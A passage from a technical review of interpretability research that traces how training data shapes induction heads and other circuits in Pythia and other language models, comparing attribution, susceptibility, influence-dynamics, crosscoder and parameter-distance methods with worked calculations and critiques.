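A model that only counts the tokens in the context gives A, cz and g a probability of one third each, for a loss of ln 3, or about 1.1 nats per token. To do better, it has to use their order. An induction head would bring the loss close to zero, so training on almost every prediction in the sequence favors forming one.

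The string also makes the right token easy to find. If a head gives position *j* a share *A*ⱼ of its attention, gradient descent pushes the attention score of that position up in proportion to

$$A_j\,(u_j - \bar{u}), \qquad \bar{u} = \sum_k A_k\, u_k$$

Here *u*ⱼ is how much attending to position *j* would help the prediction. Suppose the current token is A, 2,000 tokens precede it, and attention is still spread evenly. Let *u*ⱼ be 1 where the token at position *j* is cz and 0 elsewhere.

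- In the repeated string, a third of the positions contain cz. Their combined push is ⅓ × (1 − ⅓), or about 0.22.
- In a text where the right token occurs only once, the push is 1/2,000 × (1 − 1/2,000), or about 0.0005.

The repeated string therefore pushes attention towards the right token more than 400 times as strongly. This assumes the head already copies what it attends to, at least weakly, since otherwise attending to cz would not help.

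However, one such string cannot build an induction head on its own. The same push would also teach the head to attend from A to cz regardless of the token before cz, or to attend two positions back, and either rule predicts this string perfectly. Neither rule works on a string with different tokens and a different length. Matching the current token to the record of a previous token works on all of these strings, so this part of the push adds up over many different strings. Variety would therefore matter as well as repetition, which fits the results with synthetic text below.

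### A few strong texts, spread evenly

The top 10% of positively scored texts account for up to half of the positive influence, and the number of texts with a given score falls roughly as the cube of that score. If this power law held for all positive scores, the top 10% would account for only about 32%, so it probably describes the highest scores better than the many scores close to zero.

Chen, Luo and Pan then divided training into intervals of 100 steps and found about the same number of influential texts in each, with similar influence scores. They call this surprising because the induction score rises sharply within a short period. The even spread rules out the simple explanation that the model happened to read an unusual batch of repetitive text just before the rise.

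But the method should produce an even spread. Pythia's training data is shuffled, and a text's score does not depend on when it appears in training, so any two intervals should have similar scores. To find out whether a text matters more at step 1,400 than at step 1,000, one would have to score it with the parameters from both steps.

The swap experiment has a similar limitation. It replaced the influential texts in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential texts from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 or 1,900 to 2,000, and all three sets worked better than random texts. Influential texts from different stages are therefore interchangeable, which is good evidence that the head does not need particular texts in a particular order. But every set went into the same 100 steps, so the experiment does not show whether the head is equally sensitive to such texts throughout the window.

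### Why masking 95% of the texts does not stop the rise

When Chen, Luo and Pan masked the gradients of a random 95% of the texts in the window, the induction score still rose noticeably. Because they chose the texts at random, the mixture stayed the same, so this result need not conflict with the finding that a tenth of the texts has half of the influence and that deleting about that many delays the head. The table applies this to a Pythia batch of 1,024 sequences, assuming the top tenth has half of the positive influence.

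| | Sequences left per update | From the top tenth | Average positive influence of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1,024 | about 102 | 1 |
| Top tenth deleted | about 922 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 95% masked at random | about 51 | about 5 | 1 |

Random masking makes each update noisier but doesn't change its average direction. Pythia's optimiser, Adam, also rescales the updates, so using a twentieth of the text in a batch does not make the step twenty times smaller. Deleting the top tenth removes far less text but changes the average direction.

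Chen, Luo and Pan reconcile the three findings with an explanation they call steady accumulation. Many texts each contribute a little throughout training, and the head forms once the model has read enough tokens. Texts with high scores contribute more, so they make the head form sooner, but no single one is necessary.

The general idea seems right, but the threshold cannot be a fixed number of tokens. In Pythia 14M, the window runs from step 1,000 to step 1,999, and the score normally starts to rise steeply at about step 1,200. If the masking covered the whole window, the model learned from only about 50 steps' worth of text in that time. It would have ended the window at the equivalent of step 1,050, so with a fixed token threshold the steep rise should not have begun. Aoyama and colleagues' results are also evidence against a fixed threshold, since the number of tokens before induction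 heads appeared rose about eightfold when they raised the batch size from 16 to 512. The number of updates and their average direction matter too.

### What steady accumulation leaves out

The score probably rises suddenly because the parts of the head depend on each other. Accumulation alone does not explain it, since a constant push from the data would produce a steady rise. In the earlier two-part toy model, each part's strength grows at a rate of 0.01 at the start and 0.375 when both strengths have reached 0.5, so the same text then has more than 37 times as much effect.

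Chen, Luo and Pan offer a different explanation, which they call net positive drive. They add up the scores of all texts in the window and find that the positive scores outweigh the negative ones. By their own formula, this total is

$$\sum_z I_h(z) = -\nabla_h f_{\text{probe}}^\top\, \hat{H}_h^{-1} \sum_z \nabla_h L(z)$$

The last sum is the gradient of the training loss over the whole window. At a minimum of the loss, both this gradient and the total influence would be zero. A positive total therefore means that training on average text still improves the head, which we already know from the rising score. The positive total doesn't explain why the improvement speeds up.

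Measuring the total influence at several checkpoints would be more informative. If the parts of the head depend on each other, the same texts should have little influence during the plateau, more during the rise and less again once the head works.

### One set of texts for several heads

As described earlier, the induction heads in Pythia 14M share far more top-ranked texts with each other than with other heads. For the conference version, Chen, Luo and Pan also took the 100,000 texts that scored highest for one induction head, L3.H3, and scored them for every other head. These texts also scored high for other induction heads, but about ten times lower for most of the remaining heads.

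The shared rankings are the better evidence because the overlap between two lists of top-ranked texts does not depend on the size of the scores. A head that contributes little to copying may have a small probe gradient, which makes all its scores small regardless of the text.

This overlap also limits what the ranking can explain. If the same texts help several heads, they do not determine which head ends up doing induction. That probably depends more on the initial weights and on which head improves first.

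### Synthetic text from templates

Chen, Luo and Pan also tested whether text with the same structure but new content would help. They gave the 2,000 top-ranked texts for Pythia 14M to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, and asked it to describe the templates behind them. This produced about 900 distinct templates. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a short program for each template, and the programs generated as much new text as the researchers needed.

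They inserted this text into the training of four Pythia models shortly before or during the rise of the induction score. The table shows the score at the end of each model's window.

| Model | Texts inserted | Score without them | Score with them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 0.053 |
| Pythia 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 0.051 |
| Pythia 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | 0.048 |
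| Pythia 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | 0.050 |
| Pythia 160M, templates from its own top texts | 10,000 (presumably) | 0.508 | 0.521 | 0.013 |

The relative gains are 10% to 16% with the templates from the 14M model. They support the idea that structure matters more than meaning, since the programs kept only the structure. They also show that a ranking from a very small model can be useful for a model more than ten times its size.

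Some of Pythia 14M's gain of 0.053 could come from longer training alone. If the 100,000 inserted texts were added on top of the usual data, they added about 98 updates, and the model's score normally rises by about 0.04 per 100 steps during the steep part of the curve. In the larger models, the insertions amount to only 10 to 20 updates, so longer training is a much less likely explanation. A control with the same number of random texts would show how much longer training contributed in each row.

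Oddly, templates from Pythia 14M worked better in Pythia 160M than the 160M model's own templates. Chen, Luo and Pan take this as evidence that the same structures drive induction at every scale. That explains why the small model's templates work in the larger model, but not why the larger model's own templates work worse. The ranking may be less reliable in Pythia 160M, where roles can shift between heads during the window. DeepSeek-V3 might also have extracted a poorer set of templates the second time. The differences are small, so I would want to see several runs before drawing strong conclusions from the comparison.

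In Pythia 14M, synthetic text did better than the top-ranked natural texts with up to 50,000 insertions, but worse with 100,000. Chen, Luo and Pan attribute the reversal to the synthetic text's lack of variety. With 900 templates, 12,500 texts use each template about 14 times on average, while 100,000 texts use it about 111 times. From more copies of a template, the model may mostly learn that template, whereas more natural texts keep adding new patterns. The 14M row in the table above uses 100,000 texts, the amount at which natural text did better.

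### Does this prove a link to in-context learning?

Chen, Luo and Pan take the matching changes in the induction score and in-context learning, described earlier, as causal evidence that one supports the other. Their intervention provides stronger evidence than observing that two curves rise together, but it shows only that the texts affect both quantities, not that one affects the other.

The extra texts train the whole model, so a better test would use two runs, one where the texts update only the induction heads' weights and one where they update all the other weights. If induction heads are responsible for the improvement, most of it should appear in the first run.

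The measure of in-context learning is a version of the token-loss difference on WikiText-2. It compares the loss at token 500 with the average loss over the first 50 tokens, not with the loss at token 50 alone. (The order of subtraction in the published formula makes an improvement negative, although the text treats positive values as better.) The average includes the opening words, which the model must predict with almost no context, so the score would change if the model got better or worse at predicting those words, even if its use of long context stayed the same.

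A high token-loss difference also mostly reflects copying. Şahin and colleagues calculated it for their ordinary model and for Hapax, which they trained without a loss on repeated pairs. On all texts, the difference rose suddenly in the ordinary model and seemed to get worse over training in Hapax. When they kept only texts where copying could correctly predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, the sudden rise in the ordinary model disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly.

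Copying affects the overall loss just as strongly. After 5,000 steps, validation loss was 2.67 for the ordinary model, 3.76 for Hapax, and 2.70 for a model trained with the same number of tokens left out at random. This helps explain why texts that strengthen copying also raise the token-loss difference. The result supports a causal role for induction heads in this kind of in-context learning, but it provides little evidence about learning a task from examples.

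### More induction without better few-shot accuracy

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested few-shot accuracy directly. They trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters on the Pile and mixed in short artificial texts, each made of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. They inserted one of these before half of the natural texts at the start of training and reduced this share to zero by the end. Other models received texts that repeated the tokens in reverse order, or a mixture of both kinds. Models of the same size had the same number of updates, so the artificial texts used compute that could have gone to natural text.

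The insertions reliably increased induction-head activity in the finished models, but few-shot accuracy barely changed. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best 1-billion-parameter model with insertions averaged 24.3, compared with 24.2 for the model trained only on natural text. On 19 simpler tasks, of the kind used to find function vector heads, the natural-text model did best at this size.

Sabry and Belz also disabled the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. This reduced in-context learning more than disabling random heads did, with the largest relative drop in the models trained only on natural text. They conclude that the insertions produced more induction heads but made the model less dependent on any of them. The remaining induction heads could have compensated for the disabled ones, so the smaller drop in the models trained with insertions does not show that the extra heads were useless.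 But together with the flat accuracy, it is good evidence that adding induction does not automatically add few-shot ability.

The two studies used different texts. Repeated random tokens contain only exact repetition, while database rows and lists of drug names also repeat a pattern with different content on each line. Such patterns are more like the examples in a few-shot prompt, and they might train abilities that random repeats do not.

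*Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) tests whether in-context learning depends on parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases with a similar structure in the same text. The researchers replaced the last token of the second phrase in each pair with a random one, continued training existing models on the altered text, and compared their few-shot accuracy with that of models trained on unaltered text. Few-shot accuracy is the right quantity to measure, but the random tokens also train a model not to use parallels, so a drop in accuracy could mean that the model unlearned an ability it would have acquired even without parallels in its data.

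A similar comparison for the texts in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* would need much longer training runs. Its models train for at most 2,000 steps, while function vector scores in Pythia start to rise near step 16,000. One could delete the top-ranked texts during the early window, train normally past step 16,000, and test few-shot accuracy on tasks whose answers are not in the prompt.

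## Can data be linked to circuits without choosing a head first?

Researchers can partly link data to circuits without choosing a head first. They measure how every head in a model responds to different kinds of text, then look for heads that respond alike. In a small model, the induction heads and the heads that feed them stand out as a group. It is harder to show that the text these heads respond to also helped form them during training.

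### How each head responds to a change in the data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call this response a susceptibility, after the quantity in physics that describes how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field. They consider replacing a small share *h* of the training data *q* with text from another source *q*′, such as computer code or legal documents:

$$q_h = (1 - h)\, q + h\, q'$$

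Training on the new mixture would favour slightly different parameters. Instead of retraining for every mixture, Baker and colleagues use a probability distribution over parameter settings *w* near the trained ones, *w*\*:

$$p_h(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta\, L_h(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^* \rVert^2\Big)$$

*L*ₕ is the loss on the mixture. The constant *n*β sets how strongly the distribution favours a low loss, and γ keeps the settings close to *w*\*. For a component *C*, such as an attention head, φ_C is the rise in the overall loss when only that component's weights move. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ_C changes as *h* increases from zero:

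$$\chi_C = \frac{1}{n\beta}\, \frac{d}{dh} \langle \phi_C \rangle_h \Big|_{h=0} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\; L' - L\big)$$

*L*′ is the loss on the new source and *L* is the loss on the original data. The covariance can be estimated using only samples from the original distribution, which makes the measurement practical. The two expressions are equal because adding the new source lowers the probability of settings that do relatively badly on it. If φ_C is high in those settings, its average falls.

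The same formula works for a single token in its context, with the loss on that token in place of *L*′. Suppose researchers try three settings of one head's weights (the values are invented). The last two columns show how much more each token's loss rises than the overall loss.

| Setting | Rise in overall loss | Extra rise, token that completes a repeat | Extra rise, other token |
|---|---|---|---|
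| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.22 | −0.05 |

The covariance with the overall loss is 0.0006 for the first token and −0.00013 for the second, so the susceptibilities are −0.0006 and +0.00013. A negative value means that changes that damage the head also make the token harder to predict, which suggests that the head helps predict it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". A positive value suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict, which they call "suppression".

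To get the settings, they take small gradient steps that lower the loss, add random noise at each step and pull the parameters back towards *w*\*. They do this once for each head, with only that head's weights free to move, and once with all weights free. The estimate combines the two sets of samples:

$$\hat\chi_C = -\operatorname{mean}_C\big[\phi_C\,(L' - L)\big] + \operatorname{mean}_C\big[\phi_C\big] \cdot \operatorname{mean}_{\text{all}}\big[L' - L\big]$$

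### Five heads that respond alike

Baker and colleagues applied this to the two-layer model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, which has eight heads per layer. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and made a table for each layer, with a row for every token and a column for every head. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the rows of a table vary most.

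The first component accounts for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. All heads share it, and it mostly separates the starts of words from their endings. Baker and colleagues conclude that the strongest pattern in the model is its division of text into words. Some of this uniformity across heads may instead come from the definition, because the last average in the estimate is the same for every head. A token whose loss changes a lot when all weights move would therefore tend to affect every column similarly.

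The second component accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it separates the induction circuit from the other heads. These five heads are on one side:

- L0.H1 and L0.H4, the previous-token heads
- L0.H5, a head that attends to the current token
- L1.H6 and L1.H7, the induction heads

This component has tokens that complete a repeated pair at one end and word endings at the other. The five heads tend to express the repeats, while the other heads tend to suppress them. The circuit also appeared in the second component in three more models trained with different random seeds, so the component is unlikely to be noise, even though it explains little of the variance. The third component is related to closing brackets and includes three heads that earlier ablations had linked to bracket matching, though this correspondence is less clear.

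The calculation uses no prefix-matching scores or probe function. It returns groups of heads and their associated tokens, but people still have to interpret the groups. Baker and colleagues sorted the tokens into patterns such as "word end" and "induction", and they knew each head's role from earlier studies. Someone without this knowledge could have learned that five heads respond unusually to repeated pairs, but not that the second-layer heads use the previous-token heads' output, especially since the analysis treats the two layers separately.

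A token's susceptibility is also almost unrelated to how much its loss changes when researchers disable the head. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the method provides new information. But the weak relationship means ablation does not confirm the scores for individual tokens, even though the groups of heads match earlier ablation results.

### Watching the circuit separate

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same model through training. They described each token by its susceptibilities for all 16 heads, then used UMAP to plot the tokens on a plane, placing those with similar susceptibilities close together. The points form a long, thin shape that the researchers compare to a serpent.

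At step 9,000, tokens that complete repeated pairs were still mixed with the others. By step 17,500 they had formed a separate band along one side, and the shape had become thicker. Between the two checkpoints, the share of variance along the second component rose from 2.3% to 6.4% among these tokens. Their average susceptibility had been changing slowly since about step 2,000, well before prefix-matching scores changed rapidly. This fits Hoogland and colleagues' finding that the parts of the circuit begin to connect before they do induction.

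Wang, Baker and colleagues also unexpectedly found in the drawings that spaces following a run of other spaces split off from the main shape into what they call a spacing fin, arranged by the number of spaces before them. This suggests that the model counts spaces, perhaps to keep track of indentation in code. The pattern seems to involve many heads, and nobody has worked out a mechanism. It probably also depends on the tokenizer, which often encodes each space separately. UMAP can distort distances, so the separation of the groups is more reliable than the exact shape.

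Later work has applied the method to larger models. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) describes 780,000 tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia 14M and finds clusters that correspond to patterns in ordinary language, mathematics and code.

### Influence that depends on the stage of training

Susceptibilities describe a response at one checkpoint, but the same text may have a different effect at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues study this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They use a Bayesian influence function, which also comes from sampling parameters near a checkpoint. The influence of example *i* on example *j* is

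$$I_{ij} = -\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\, \ell_j)$$

where ℓ is the loss on each example. If both losses tend to rise and fall together, the influence is negative and training on one example helps with the other. The formula requires no Hessian, so directions without curvature do not cause the usual problem of dividing by zero.

Suppose that a model is changing from an old solution to a new one, and that a share π of the probability is already on the new one. The covariance then contains an additional term, which contributes

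$$-\pi(1 - \pi)\, \delta_i\, \delta_j$$

to the influence, where δ is the difference between an example's average losses under the two solutions. If the new solution lowers both losses by 2 nats, this contribution is −0.19 when π is 5%, −1 when π is 50% and −0.19 again when π is 95%. Influence can therefore peak in the middle of a transition. If the new solution lowers one loss but raises the other, the contribution is positive, so the influence can also change sign.

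Lee, Smith and colleagues first tested this on a small linear network that learns the properties of animals and plants. The network learns to distinguish animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Early in training, the "dog" example helps the network learn about "sparrow", since both are animals. Later, when the network has to separate mammals from birds, the same example interferes with learning about "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" gave curves similar to the estimated influence. The researchers also removed "dog" for just 100 epochs at different points in training, and the effect on "cat" was largest when they removed it at the peak of its estimated influence.

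Methods such as TracIn add up an example's effects over training. If the example helps at one stage and harms at another, its total can be close to zero even though it mattered at both.

In Pythia 14M, the influence between tokens that complete repeated pairs began to strengthen at step 128 and kept strengthening for about 30,000 steps. Lee, Smith and colleagues interpret step 128 as the beginning of the induction circuit. That seems too early, because the model's induction score does not rise steeply until about step 1,200. Their definition of repeated pairs also includes common pairs such as "of the", which a model can learn without induction.

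A clearer result came from another Pythia 14M model, trained with a checkpoint every 100 steps and tested on random sequences that were each written out twice. Influence between the second halves of different sequences rose sharply, while influence involving the first halves stayed low. Shared words cannot explain this, because the sequences had no tokens in common. The induction score began to rise slightly before the influence did, so in this experiment influence was not an early sign that the heads were forming.

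### Repetition at the wrong time

Chen, Luo and Pan's scores don't show whether the same text matters more at some steps than at others. Lee, Smith and colleagues tested this by training a 3-million-parameter model on the Pile for 15,000 steps. In separate runs with the same initial weights and data order, they quadrupled the loss for 500 steps on tokens that complete repeated pairs.

| Start of the 500 steps | Effect on induction heads |
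|---|---|
| 0 or 1,000 | Delayed, or no stable heads |
| 2,000 | Little change in timing |
| 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000 | Formed sooner |

The heads formed at about step 7,000 without intervention, and as early as step 5,000 with extra weight at the right time. This is good evidence that timing matters, but no control run put extra weight on other tokens. The intervention was also large. If the upweighted tokens make up 32% of the text, as repeated pairs do in Şahin and colleagues' version of the Pile, multiplying their loss by four gives them about 65% of the total weight.

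The harmful effect of early repetition does not fit the earlier two-part toy model, in which extra training at any point on the plateau makes the loss drop sooner. This may be because the extra weight first strengthens a simpler solution, such as raising the probability of every token already in the context. Edelman and colleagues found signs that such solutions delay induction heads.

Lee, Smith and colleagues also argue that the measured influence predicts which interventions will help. In the control run, influence between induction tokens fell slowly for the first 2,000 steps and then faster, and extra weight helped only during the faster fall. But the timing of the extra weight alone would distinguish the successful runs from the unsuccessful ones just as well. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need models in which the influence changes at different times.

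### Following features instead of heads

Some researchers look for changes in a model's features, which can be spread over many heads and neurons. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) do this with crosscoders in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns one shared set of features for several checkpoints, so researchers can see when each feature appears. Most features began to form around a specific point in training, and more complex ones appeared later. Ge and colleagues describe an early phase in which the model learns statistics of the text, followed by one in which it learns features.

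*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares checkpoints of Pythia 1B at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Features that respond to particular tokens gave way to more general grammatical ones, even after accuracy on the test tasks had levelled off.

Crosscoders can show when a feature appears in training without anyone choosing the feature first, but the timing does not identify the texts that produced it. One could list all the text Pythia was trained on just before a feature appeared, but that text might contain nothing unusual, as with induction heads.

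### Attributing data to a learned rule

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, by Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, starts from a behaviour, which is refusal in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. The researchers chose 75 sparse-autoencoder features that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, then fitted a linear rule that predicts how likely the model is to begin its reply with "I can't":

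$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

*X* contains the features' activations on several thousand prompts, *Y* contains the log-probabilities of "I can't", and *W* contains one weight per feature. The constant λ keeps the weights from becoming too large. To score a fine-tuning example, the researchers take one training step on it and estimate how *W* changes. They separate changes in the features from changes in the tendency to refuse.

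They did this for 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half answers to harmless ones. One refusal concerned a story about murdering a warthog. It strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes, as expected, but also the link between refusal and descriptions of religious and ethnic groups.

The rule captures only part of the model's behaviour. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. Its advantage over guessing was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, where it was 63.9% accurate compared with 50%.

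The researchers then fine-tuned the model with and without the examples whose main effects seemed misplaced. Another language model judged the replies to 200 prompts.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 74% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% |
| Without examples removed automatically | 80.0% | 96% |
| Without examples that people removed after the method flagged them | 84.0% | 96% |

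Automatic removal improved the result by one prompt, and removal with human review by nine. Each version was fine-tuned with only one random seed, and no run removed randomly chosen examples for comparison. The gain could therefore come from human judgement, or from having fewer examples that encourage refusal.

### Progress towards the final parameters

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, avoid choosing even a behaviour. They measure how much closer an update brings the parameters θ to their final values θ\*:

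$$\text{contribution}_t = \lVert \theta^* - \theta_t \rVert^2 - \lVert \theta^* - \theta_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

If an update moves a parameter from 5 units to 4 units away from its final value, the contribution is the drop in squared distance, 25 − 16 = 9. An update that moves the parameter further away has a negative contribution. Nishida and colleagues divide each update among its examples according to their gradients, and use public checkpoints to approximate the steps in between.

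The study covered 18 training runs from Pythia and PolyPythia, with models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia 1.4B, scientific and technical texts were common among the lowest contributors in the first half of training, and literary texts became more common among them later. The lowest contributors changed in broadly similar ways in models with at least 410 million parameters, but not in the two smallest models. The highest contributors showed no single trend across all sizes.

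The approximation is weakest when induction heads form. Nishida and colleagues retrained three parts of Pythia 70M's run and saved a checkpoint at every step. The correlation between the approximate and exact contributions was 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, compared with 0.95 between steps 100,000 and 101,000. The scores also depend on the endpoint. For Pythia 1.4B, scores measured against the parameters at step 30,000 had an average correlation of −0.55 with the original scores, which used the final parameters.

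This dependence on the endpoint would be especially problematic for induction heads that later change roles. A text that helped Pythia 1B's L5.H7 do induction could count as a step in the wrong direction, because that head ended up as an attention sink. Nishida and colleagues' measure could be extended to circuits, which they did not study. Squared distance is a sum over parameters, so one could calculate a separate contribution for every head without choosing one first.

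### How the methods compare

| Method | What researchers must choose | Cost | Largest model | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution to one head | A head and its function | About 800 GPU-hours for the whole study | 7 billion parameters; 160 million with retraining | Changes how fast heads form |
| Susceptibilities | Components and sample texts | About $5,000 per checkpoint for Pythia 1.4B | 1.4 billion | Checked against known head roles instead |
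| Stagewise influence | Groups of examples or tokens | 800 samples per checkpoint for Pythia 14M | 14 million | Supports it in a toy network; timing tested in a 3-million-parameter model |
| Crosscoders | Checkpoints and a layer | Training a crosscoder | At least 1 billion | Attribution analyses instead |
| Attribution to a learned rule | A behaviour and a set of features | One training step per example, then thousands of test prompts | 3 billion | Preliminary, without a random control |
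| Distance to final parameters | An endpoint | 1,000 or more gradients per checkpoint interval | 12 billion | Checks the approximation, not the effect of the data |

Susceptibilities take a lot of compute because each head needs its own samples. Even for four models with 3 million parameters, scoring single tokens at one checkpoint took 800 GPU-hours. The calculation is feasible at 1.4 billion parameters, at an estimated cost of $5,000, but Baker and colleagues do not expect principal component analysis alone to reveal interesting structure in larger models.

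In all these methods, an association between a kind of text and a component does not prove that the text caused the component to form. For example, code contains both repeated names and long runs of spaces, so a head that responds to one may appear to respond to the other.

Baker and colleagues' susceptibility is more than an observed correlation because, for the distribution over parameters near the trained ones, the covariance is exactly the response to a specified change in the data. Ordinary training, which takes one path from random weights, may not respond in the same way. As with influence functions, an estimate at the end of training also describes the finished circuit rather than how it formed.

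Lee, Smith and colleagues have stronger evidence of the data's effect because they changed the training data at particular times and observed the result. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr also change the model, by taking a training step on each example, but they measure the effect on a rule that only partly describes the model's behaviour. Crosscoders can link features to performance but do not show what produced those features. Nishida and colleagues state that their scores do not establish the effect of changing the data.

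Researchers could test susceptibilities with the deletion and duplication experiments that Chen, Luo and Pan used. At a checkpoint where Pythia 14M's induction score is starting to rise, they would look for a group of heads that respond alike and rank the training texts by that shared response. They would then retrain the model without the top tenth of those texts, and separately without an equally repetitive set of other texts. If induction heads formed later in the first run than in the second, the researchers would have found texts that help build the circuit without first choosing a head.
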